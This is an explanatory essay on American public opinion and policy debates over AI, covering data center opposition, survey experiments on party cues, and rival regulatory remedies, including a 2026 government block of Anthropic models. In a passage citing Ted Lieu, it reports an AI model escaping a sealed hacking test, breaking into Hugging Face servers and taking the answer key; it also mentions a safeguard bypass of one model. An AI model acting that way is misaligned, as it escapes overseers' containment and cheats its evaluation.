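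AI may help to supply energy in several ways, which are at very different stages. The closest to practical use is helping to run the electricity grid. New power plants often wait years while engineers study whether the lines can carry their output. In April 2025 PJM, which manages the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., announced that it would use Google's AI tools to speed up this work. If this succeeds, new plants would supply power sooner, without any scientific breakthrough.

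The benefits of AI in materials science are further off. In 2023 DeepMind predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable, and a few of them might make better batteries or solar cells. Critics who examined the list found little evidence that many were both new and useful, and researchers still have to make and test each one.

Hopes like Fisher's rest on fusion, since a working plant could produce vast amounts of power from very little fuel. The fuel has to be so hot that magnets must hold it away from the reactor walls. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers used AI to adjust those magnets in an experimental reactor, and in 2024 a team at a San Diego reactor trained AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. These are advances in control, but nobody sells electricity from fusion, and a commercial plant would also need materials that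 survive the heat and a price that customers will pay.

AI already uses a lot of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. So households can end up paying higher electricity bills because of AI long before they benefit from it, if they ever do.

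### Not near my home

Hope for medical advances doesn't make people welcome data centers. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reported a poll of 4,118 registered voters, conducted by text message from May 15 to 28, 2026. Among Democrats, 66% supported a national halt to new data center construction and 19% opposed it. Among Republicans, 55% supported it and 28% opposed it. Majorities of voters in both parties therefore agree on a drastic remedy. The Republican majority is striking because the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left.

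Opinion on having a data center nearby is less clear. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that 65% of adults, including majorities of both parties, opposed one in their area, and fewer than 20% were in favor. But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) described a poll from the same month in which 38% would support one near their home and 34% would oppose it. The Virginia researchers asked about a center "to support artificial intelligence", which may have reminded people of other things they dislike about AI. Many people also know little about data centers. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them as of January.

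Offering compensation also makes a difference. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, found that 43% of respondents, including half of Republicans, chose building data centers under clear rules that repaid communities for water and electricity, while 41% opposed building. Only a third of Trump's voters objected to a data center within three miles of home in a July Politico poll covered by the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

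| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, May 2026 | Support a national moratorium | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| Washington Examiner, July 2026 | Oppose a data center within 3 miles | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |
| Third Way | Support building if communities are repaid | 37% | 50% | 13 |
| Pew Research Center, Jan. 2026 | Mostly bad for the environment | 50% | 31% | 19 |
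| Pew Research Center, same survey | Mostly bad for home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Pew Research Center, same survey | Mostly bad for local quality of life | 37% | 24% | 13 |

Republican and Democratic opponents of data centers share more of their reasons than the parties' politicians do. When the University of Virginia asked people for their reasons, opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most. Democrats mentioned the environment much more often, but that difference comes largely from liberal Democrats. Pew found that 66% of them thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of other Democrats and 31% of Republicans. Some Republicans talk about land instead. According to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor who backed a local moratorium, called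 it a question of "what's the best use for the land".

Some members of Congress who support the pause want construction to stop until AI itself is safe. A farmer who supports it because he is worried about his well may not care about that, and he might leave the coalition if the government solved the water problem.

Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor", and that those that accept them can have lower taxes and more jobs. Some evidence supports him. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that extra tax revenue from a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, had paid for teachers' bonuses of up to $50,000. Pew's respondents were also more likely to think that data centers are good for local jobs and tax revenue than that they are bad for them.

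Residents may still disagree with leaders of their own party. Heatmap reported that Missouri's Republican governor and the White House celebrated a $15 billion Google project in strongly Republican Montgomery County while residents were suing the county to stop an Amazon data center across the road. In Maine, Democratic legislators sought a moratorium and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Officials can also disagree about who has the authority to decide. Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked Cochise County in November to delay a decision on a SpaceX data center. The county board told her that zoning was a local matter, and its chair said he wanted to treat a data center like any other applicant.

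### Who pays for the wires

Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and substations for one data center. If regulators spread the cost over a million customers, each pays $400 for something most of them will never use. If the data center agrees to pay in equal installments over 20 years but closes after five, someone else has to cover the remaining $300 million.

Data centers don't always raise electricity bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share if the lines have spare capacity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest tended to have smaller price increases. Their study predates the largest AI data centers, and the pattern may not hold where utilities must build new plants quickly. Voters don't blame only data centers for higher energy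 costs. In a Pew poll, 64% said a major reason was that utilities want to make money, and Marshall (2026), in *64% of Americans blame utilities for surging power prices*, noted that both parties considered utilities a main culprit.

Almost every legislator agrees that households shouldn't subsidize AI companies. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (CBS News, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, 2026). But the bill would only require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the upgrades they need, and regulators could then decide not to (ABC News, *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers*, 2026). Its supporters called it a "modest first start".

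A much stronger measure became law on December 3, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act requires data centers to pay the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Utilities must get financial guarantees before they build, which addresses the risk that a customer leaves after five years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity sales between states, has 90 days to propose the detailed rules. The rules will have to cover how costs are assigned, which is easy when a wire serves one building but difficult when rising demand raises electricity prices across a whole region.

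The parties divided over the rest of the act, which speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms, gas pipelines and much else. It passed the Senate 62–33, with 15 Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). It passed the House 249–176, with 46 Democrats in favor. Most House Democrats voted no, as Blum (2026) noted in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, so despite its name the act did not have majority support in both parties.

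Democrats wanted clean, cheap power but disagreed about whether Trump would use the act's faster permits to deliver it. Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped negotiate the act, expected more energy and lower bills. The wind and solar industry agreed, because its best sites are far from cities and new transmission lines can take a decade to approve. The act also makes it harder for a president to cancel permits, which could protect wind farms from Trump. Senator Jeff Merkley replied that renewable power does nothing for the climate if the same law leads companies to burn more gas. Environmental groups objected to narrower reviews and fewer chances to sue, especially while Trump's appointees run the agencies that issue the permits.

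### The cure arrives everywhere, the data center in one place

In the Annenberg survey, 57% of respondents expected AI to help medicine, but only 21% supported a new data center in their area. The same people answered both questions, which were asked separately, so at least 36% expected the medical gains without supporting a local data center. These views are consistent, because a new drug reaches patients wherever the computers are, and each town does best if another town hosts them. Measuring how much people want the medical gains would require a survey question that attaches a price to them, such as a higher electricity bill.

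People also differ over whether they will share in the gains, and someone who wants a cure to exist may not expect to be able to afford it. In Pew's health survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults.

A University of Virginia survey asked people who didn't support a data center nearby what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost about $240 million in a typical county, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. The median was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year and $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. If companies buy consent where it costs least, they will build in poorer places, whose residents are also the least likely to believe that AI will make patients healthier.

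## Experiments: how party loyalty and the price of a remedy change answers

Survey experiments can show why Republicans and Democrats differ over an AI rule, which an ordinary poll can't. Republicans might dislike the rule itself, its cost or the Democrat who proposed it. To separate these reasons, researchers randomly give people different versions of a question, so the groups that see each version differ only by chance.

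Suppose 1,000 Republicans read about a law that would require licenses for powerful AI models, and half of them, picked at random, also read that Trump opposes it. If 55% of those who didn't read that sentence support the law and 40% of those who did support it, the gap is 15 points. With 500 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so the sentence must have changed some answers.

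### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) offered it as a partial explanation of why Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats about climate science. In one of their experiments, participants read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, along with either a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

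Democrats may have had no objection to either remedy. In a study about crime, Campbell and Kay found similar skepticism among supporters of gun control, who played down the danger of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

If AI works the same way, agreement about how likely a danger is will depend on the remedy people have in mind. A Republican might take the risk of an AI-enabled coup less seriously after hearing that the remedy is a new federal licensing agency. A Democrat might doubt that China could overtake the United States in AI if the proposed remedy is to exempt AI companies from state laws. Trump's dismissal of existential risk, coupled with a warning about losing to China, fits this pattern, but he may just think the risk is tiny.

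The 2014 result has other possible explanations. People who dislike regulation may have used their answers about temperatures to protest against it, without believing anything different. They may also have trusted the scientific statement less because it came with a policy they considered foolish, which can be a reasonable way to judge a source.

Later research suggests smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Campbell, ran five replication studies of three much-cited strategies for talking about climate change and found limited evidence that they persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. Six of these shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. Environmental attitudes aren't quite the same as belief in a temperature forecast, but a 33-point difference among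 Republicans looks very large beside these results. Advocates who hope to win over one party by pairing an AI danger with a remedy that party likes better should probably expect a much smaller effect.

Ordinary polls can't show whether people's beliefs about a problem shape their views on the remedy or the other way around. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among both Democrats and Republicans, but they pointed out that opposition to the policy could be causing the disbelief. The same uncertainty applies to polls in which the people most worried about AI also want the most regulation.

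### Who backs the proposal

A party cue is a signal of which party or leader backs a proposal, and people use it to form their own view. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge welfare plans. Liberals supported even a harsh plan when told that Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even a lavish one when told that Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the plans on their merits.

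The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested whether Republicans would follow Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they reported that Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, including the liberal one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

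Most people know little about AI policy, so party cues could have a powerful effect on their answers. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, provides weaker evidence of this than a direct test like the hypothetical licensing law would, because it did not vary the cue. In the poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump did the same, while 42% thought he put innovation first. At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) therefore put safety first while believing that Trump did the opposite.

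This could mean that Republicans are resisting Trump's lead on AI, or that many don't know his position. The same poll provides some evidence for the second explanation. In it, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were unsure about it and 18% disapproved. People who are unsure could change their views the most once a particular bill becomes known as one that Trump opposes.

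Republicans also hear conflicting cues. Trump wants to override state AI laws, while several Republican governors, legislators and commentators want to keep them. In Cohen's experiments the party took a single position, which was much easier to follow. As long as Republican leaders are divided, their voters can support an AI rule without feeling disloyal, though Democratic leaders' support for the same rule could still put them off. When Van Boven and colleagues varied which party backed a climate policy, supporters of both parties thought less of it when the other party backed it. Party cues therefore mostly affect judgements about the remedy, and can divide voters over a bill even when they agree about the harm.

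### Choosing between packages of rules

Real proposals have several features at once, and a person may like some and dislike others. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features researchers set at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Their respondents saw pairs of proposals like this one:

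| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rule | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | Nationally | Internationally |

Someone might pick Proposal 1 for any of its three features, so one choice isn't enough to tell which feature mattered. But each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The features varied independently, so safety proposals came from governments about as often as from firms. If people chose safety proposals more often than proposals with other purposes, the purpose must have been the reason.

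Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a difference about four times the effect of either other feature. That figure understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the remaining 57%, the gap must have been about 12 ÷ 0.57, or 21 points, which means respondents chose safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%. Likely voters in *Trump and AI* chose safety by a wider margin, 76% to 12%. People may care less about safety when they also have to think about who would write the rules.

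Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. They also preferred governments to technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Nearly 44% of the Americans failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions. But across the seven countries, preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed, so careless answers don't explain the main results.

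Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favor government rules more than people on the right, but they found that ideology did not shape preferences over the design of regulation. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that Republicans and Democrats could agree on a remedy. The study measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and did not compare Republicans with Democrats. It also combined all seven countries, so a divide that exists mainly in the United States could have disappeared in the average. The proposals also had no sponsor or price, whereas American voters will usually hear about both.

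Political scientists also disagree about what can be inferred about majorities from conjoint results. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in 2022 that a feature can win on average even though most people prefer the alternative. For example, suppose 100 people choose between proposals that vary only in purpose (safety or innovation) and author. Forty care only about safety. The other 60 slightly prefer innovation, but they choose by author whenever the authors differ. When one proposal offers safety and the other innovation, the 40 always pick safety. The authors differ in half of these pairs, and in half of those, the safety proposal comes from the author the 60 prefer, so the 60 pick safety a quarter of the time. Safety therefore wins 40 + 15 = 55% of the choices, although 60 of the 100 people would rather have innovation.

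Defenders of the method, including Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller, reply that politicians still need to know the average, because it predicts how many votes a position will gain or lose. The criticism and the reply are both right. For AI, ordinary polls supply what the average leaves out, since they find majorities for safety in both parties when people consider nothing else.

### How few voters desert their own side

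Researchers have used the same technique to measure how much people care about abuses of power. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 American voters in 2018 to make 16 choices between imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age, profession and other features. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor of his own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

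One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had said that such positions were undemocratic. Yet taking one reduced a candidate's average share of the vote only from 50.0% to 38.3%. In match-ups that resembled real elections, where Republicans tend to hold conservative views and Democrats liberal ones, the loss was 3.5 percentage points.

Party loyalty explains part of this. When both candidates were democratic, 63.1% of respondents voted for their own party's candidate over the other party's. When their own party's candidate was undemocratic, 54.8% still did, so about 13% of the candidate's supporters (8.3 of 63.1 points) deserted him. Republicans and Democrats both punished the other party's undemocratic candidates more than their own, and to about the same extent.

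Executive aggrandizement, meaning an executive's attempts to escape the limits that legislatures and courts impose, was also among the offenses that voters punished least. They punished attacks on the press and the rule of law more severely, and extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely still. Fisher may be right that nobody wants an executive who can seize unlimited power, but Graham and Svolik's results suggest that many people who agree with him would vote for one who took a step in that direction if the alternative were the other party, because they give that harm little weight against everything else an election decides.

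Choices between imaginary candidates have no real consequences, so real voters might behave differently. Graham and Svolik tried to answer this objection by studying Montana's 2017 special election for the US House. The day before the vote, one of the major-party candidates attacked a reporter. Most voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted after the news broke. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, while those in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal.

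A loss of 3.5 points would still defeat a candidate who was otherwise heading for 52% of the vote, and many presidential elections are closer than that. This electoral check is weakest where one party dominates.

It's harder to say how voters would respond to a president who used AI to gain power. Many more might desert him if he sent robots to surround the Capitol, which is far worse than anything in the experiment. But most of the methods Rozenshtein describes are gradual and at least arguably legal, much like the positions Graham and Svolik tested.

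Party loyalty may not be the only reason people accept such steps. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Larry Bartels said that many Republicans' tolerance of anti-democratic measures did not come from support for Trump. In his study, he attributed it mainly to ethnic antagonism. If he is right, a different Republican leader would not necessarily change those voters' minds.

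### Whose president is it?

Political scientists disagree about whether people object to presidential power itself or only to what a particular president does with it. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner (2017) ran five survey experiments on unilateral action, in which a president makes policy without Congress. They concluded that Americans judge it by whether they like the president's party and policy, and don't instinctively reject it as a threat to checks and balances.

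Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski (2018) found more public concern about how a policy is made. In their experiments, people thought less of presidents and candidates who pursued a policy through unilateral power than of those who pursued the same policy through legislation. Both findings can be true, since a president may lose a little support by bypassing Congress but keep nearly all of his own party because most of his supporters care more about the policy than about how he enacts it.

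This matters for who should have authority over AI. In the Pew survey, two months after Trump took office, Republicans trusted the government to regulate AI more than Democrats did, which looks more like Christenson and Kriner's result. But these experiments used familiar policies that the president announced openly. People can judge an executive order when they hear about it, but they would have much less chance to punish a president for secretly using AI to read officials' emails.

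### When safety means falling behind

Most AI poll questions about safety don't mention its price. Some do, but pollsters don't randomly vary it, so it's hard to tell how much of any change in answers comes from the price and how much from other differences in wording.

The clearest example is a Politico poll from September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) broke down some of the poll's results by 2024 vote. At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity was seen by 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters, while 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters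 supported a pause in development.

The gap between Harris and Trump voters grew only from 10 points on belief in the danger to 14 on support for a pause. Support for a pause was 12 points lower than belief in the danger among Harris voters and 16 points lower among Trump voters. Because Trump voters started lower, a majority of them believed in the danger but only a minority supported a pause, so the two groups agreed about the likelihood of the danger but disagreed about the remedy. But Trump voters weren't firmly against a pause. Only 40% of them wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, and the rest were undecided or chose something else. Most of them also believed in the danger, whereas a strong form of solution aversion would predict that they'd deny it because they disliked the remedy.

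Trump voters disagree about whether to put AI safety ahead of beating China. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* reported that 54% of those who did not identify with his MAGA movement put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed AI faster. Those who did identify with MAGA split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China even if that meant fewer safeguards.

In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll wanted AI developed carefully, while the other two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This seemed to show a much larger majority for caution, but the question didn't include the risk that caution might let China win. Politico's question included the drawback of each choice. AP-NORC's question about keeping AI under human control, which Labow reported,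 included no drawbacks.

The behavior of other countries affects opinion even more when the question is about weapons. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall described, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support these weapons.

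Gallup's comparison wasn't randomized, but Michael Horowitz had already found the same pattern in randomized experiments. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he reported that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Because these experiments were randomized, they show that people who dislike the weapons become more willing to accept them when the alternative is to face them without having any.

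This helps to explain why three-quarters of Republicans and Democrats favored a treaty against autonomous weapons in the Program for Public Consultation's survey, even though Gallup found so much support for building them. A treaty is meant to restrain other countries too. It is consistent to want every country to give up these weapons and also want the United States to build them if China does. Someone who holds both views would stop supporting the treaty if China refused to sign, or if he came to believe that inspectors couldn't catch China cheating.

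## Policy argument: the competing remedies and why each side distrusts the other's

Two people who both dread a robot army may want opposite laws, because each law gives the power to prevent it to someone the other person fears. A regulator strong enough to stop an AI company usually answers to the president. If Congress leaves the companies alone, the president gains no new authority over them, but a few executives may become too powerful for anyone to check. The main remedies would shift power like this:

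| Remedy | Whose power it reduces | Whose power it increases |
|---|---|---|
| A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | AI companies | The president, who appoints the regulator and can usually fire its leaders |
| Light regulation, to stay ahead of China | Regulators and state governments | AI companies |
| Open models and many suppliers | The leading AI companies | Smaller companies and private citizens, but also criminals |
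| Limits on the government's own AI | The president | Congress, the courts and whoever builds their AI |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons | Armed forces that lead in the technology | Inspectors, and any country that cheats |
| A pause in developing more powerful AI | The leading companies and countries | Inspectors, and anyone who carries on in secret |

Politicians in both parties share the worry behind these remedies. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025) named several politicians warning about AI, including the progressive Democrat Elizabeth Warren, the centrist Democrat Rahm Emanuel and the populist Republican Josh Hawley. It found that they had mostly stayed at the edges of the debate.

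### A regulator that can block a model

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a progressive Democrat from California, describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave a model in a sealed environment without internet access. The model broke out, got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answer key, though nobody had told it to attack anyone. Lieu concludes that companies can't be sure they can contain their own systems.

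Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Republican from Texas, want frontier AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or switch off their most powerful models. Under their proposal, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or, as a last resort, a shutdown if a model posed a catastrophic risk. Lieu compares this to government recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. Hawley, who has spent years attacking the power of technology companies, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2023 to propose that an independent body license advanced models.

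Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported making companies keep the ability to shut down their models, but the result doesn't show whom those voters would trust to order a shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security also enforces immigration law, so its secretary would be regulating models that the department might want to use. The power to order a shutdown would do little to stop a president who misused AI, because he could fire a secretary who tried to use that power against him.

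### Rivers, broadcasters and AI models

Fisher's *The realpolitik AI* argues that regulating AI is unusually risky for democracy by contrasting it with rules about rivers, national parks and speed limits, which are among the most harmless regulations. Officials of both parties have been accused of using other ordinary regulations against their opponents. In 1972, Nixon told aides that *The Washington Post* would have trouble renewing the federal licenses of its television stations. In *NRA v. Vullo*, a New York insurance regulator was accused of using her power over insurers to punish a gun-rights group.

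Fisher is right that AI has an additional danger. An agency that takes over an AI model can use it to read emails, write propaganda or direct drones, whereas an inspector who closes a factory for polluting a river doesn't get to use the factory. The danger is smaller when an agency can only block a model's release, because it doesn't get to use the model. But a company waiting for permission to sell a product worth billions has a strong incentive to agree if the same government asks for an early copy, or for a version that refuses fewer orders.

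Congress could make such bargains harder to strike. It could define the danger in the statute, so that officials would have to show, for example, that a model gave substantial help to people making biological weapons. It could also decide who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to show regulators that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a federal agency that wants to stop a merger generally has to persuade a judge. If the rules for AI worked like those for mergers, an administration trying to punish a critic would need evidence that could survive in court. Judges have also become less deferential to agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop accepting agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

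A model that is very good at hacking could do a lot of damage while a court hears the evidence. A short emergency block that expired unless a judge extended it would solve much of this problem. But judges tend to trust the executive on national security, which is the reason it would most often give for a block.

An independent regulator would offer less protection than it once would have. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can rarely stop a president from firing the heads of independent agencies over policy, and a new AI agency would lack the history that sets the Federal Reserve apart.

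### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the government blocked two models without any AI statute. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable to the public only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

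At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a license to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company said it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. Other officials said they had spent hours trying to get the company to cooperate.

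Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. If Sacks is right, the government acted against a company that had refused to fix a dangerous product. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

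The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the letter relied on a 2018 export control law and a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the department often sends such private letters about computer chips but had never sent one this broad.

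On June 26 a second letter let some "trusted partners" use Mythos, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on protocols for the models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported that a customer with employees in Canada had sued but dropped the case once access returned. So no judge decided whether the department had the power to impose the controls, and it could try to impose them again.

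Lieu argues that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" because no statute set out thresholds or gradual steps. He exaggerates when he says there was nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, since the June 26 letter was a middle step, though it came two weeks late. Opponents of a statute can answer that improvised power is at least weak, since the controls lasted only 18 days and might have been struck down in court. A clear law would make the next shutdown easier to defend.

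But their weakness did little to help Anthropic, which complied within hours on the evening of June 12. The government also obtained promises from the company without having to prove its case. On this evidence Lieu has the better argument, because the lack of an AI statute did not stop the executive from acting and meant that it did not have to explain itself.

A new statute would solve this only if it also barred the improvised route. Otherwise a president could still use the old power, which lacks the new one's safeguards. Even an explicit ban might not stop a president. In 1978 Congress made a special court's procedures the exclusive means of wiretapping Americans for intelligence, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's administration bypassed the court, citing his powers as commander in chief.

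### Staying ahead of China

Supporters of light regulation tend to think the worst concentration of power would be in China's hands. If China's government had far better AI than anyone else, American checks and balances wouldn't protect Americans from it. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Libertarians also believe, regardless of China, that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for this.

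Dean Ball, lead writer of Trump's July 2025 AI plan, makes a more cautious case in 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025). He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, yet he wants to wait before passing major laws. He says that nobody knows enough about what form the technology will take and that early rules are hard to undo. A law written to prevent rogue AI might entrench a few big companies, whose power could turn out to be the real problem. He also expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect their members' jobs. His examples include laws that block AI mental health services.

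Ball supports some regulation. He fought one California safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor a year later, and he favors transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would be useful in almost any future. He would choose which companies to regulate by their research spending instead of the computing power they use to train a model. Research spending is tax-deductible, so companies already track it closely and have no reason to understate it. He would also have private bodies examine how a company manages risk, as bank supervisors do, instead of approving each product. The government would charter and audit these bodies.

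His approach gives up less than a promise to leave companies alone, but it depends on having enough time to react once a danger becomes clear. Bank supervision isn't free of politics either. Much of it is confidential, and Republicans have accused supervisors of privately pressing banks to drop conservative customers. In June 2026, an administration committed to light regulation imposed a drastic control within two days of a warning. Nolan reported that Ball, who had worked for that administration, called the move "simply cartoonish".

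Light regulation also does little about private power. Ball himself says that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". Fisher argues that such a company might be harder to restrain than today's largest companies. Talented employees can now leave and start a competitor, and no company can hire enough of them to dominate every industry. If AI does their work, a company can buy more of it without the risk that it will leave.

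Progressives see a few billionaires escaping democratic control. Many conservatives remember federal officials urging social media companies to remove posts, and expect an AI regulator to do worse. Both sides have grounds for suspicion, and both fears could be justified at once if a company depends on government contracts while the government depends on its models.

### Many models instead of a few

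If anyone can download a good model, neither a company nor a government can easily keep the benefits of AI to itself. Ball says he first defended open models for this reason, although in public he talked more about innovation. He compares the danger to the situation in South Korea, where a few families control companies that account for much of the economy.

Fisher admires this aim but doubts that it would work. If a citizen and a large company have the same model, but the company can afford to run it 100 times as much, the company will get much better results. In *Rapid fire governance*, another chapter of his book, Fisher therefore proposes guaranteeing everyone an amount of computing power that they could not sell or give away. That would be very expensive, and the government would have to run or supervise the distribution of computing power that Fisher wants citizens to use against an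 overbearing government.

Open models can also help criminals, and developers can't recall a model once it's released. Fisher wants open models to be strong enough to help citizens follow what their leaders are doing, but too weak to help build weapons of mass destruction. Even this libertarian remedy would need a regulator to enforce that limit. Ball would accept more risk because he thinks a government able to stop every malicious developer would have to intrude massively into private life. He prefers several imperfect defenses, such as having DNA manufacturers screen their customers and orders.

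Some members of both parties support spreading government contracts among many suppliers. In December 2024 Warren and Eric Schmitt, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, proposed rules to protect competition among the Pentagon's AI and cloud suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it less likely that one company's hidden loyalty could reach the whole army. But it doesn't make it harder for a president to find an obedient model. If four companies refuse to remove a safeguard, he can use a fifth that agrees, or an open model, which requires no company's agreement.

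### Rules for the government's own AI

In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* uses the case to show what a government could lose by replacing people with machines, and proposes limits on how the government itself uses AI. For weapons, a law could cap how much autonomous force one person commands, require several people to authorize its use, or require weapons to stop working outside a set area. Under a combination of these rules, a general couldn't send a swarm of drones into Washington on his own authority.

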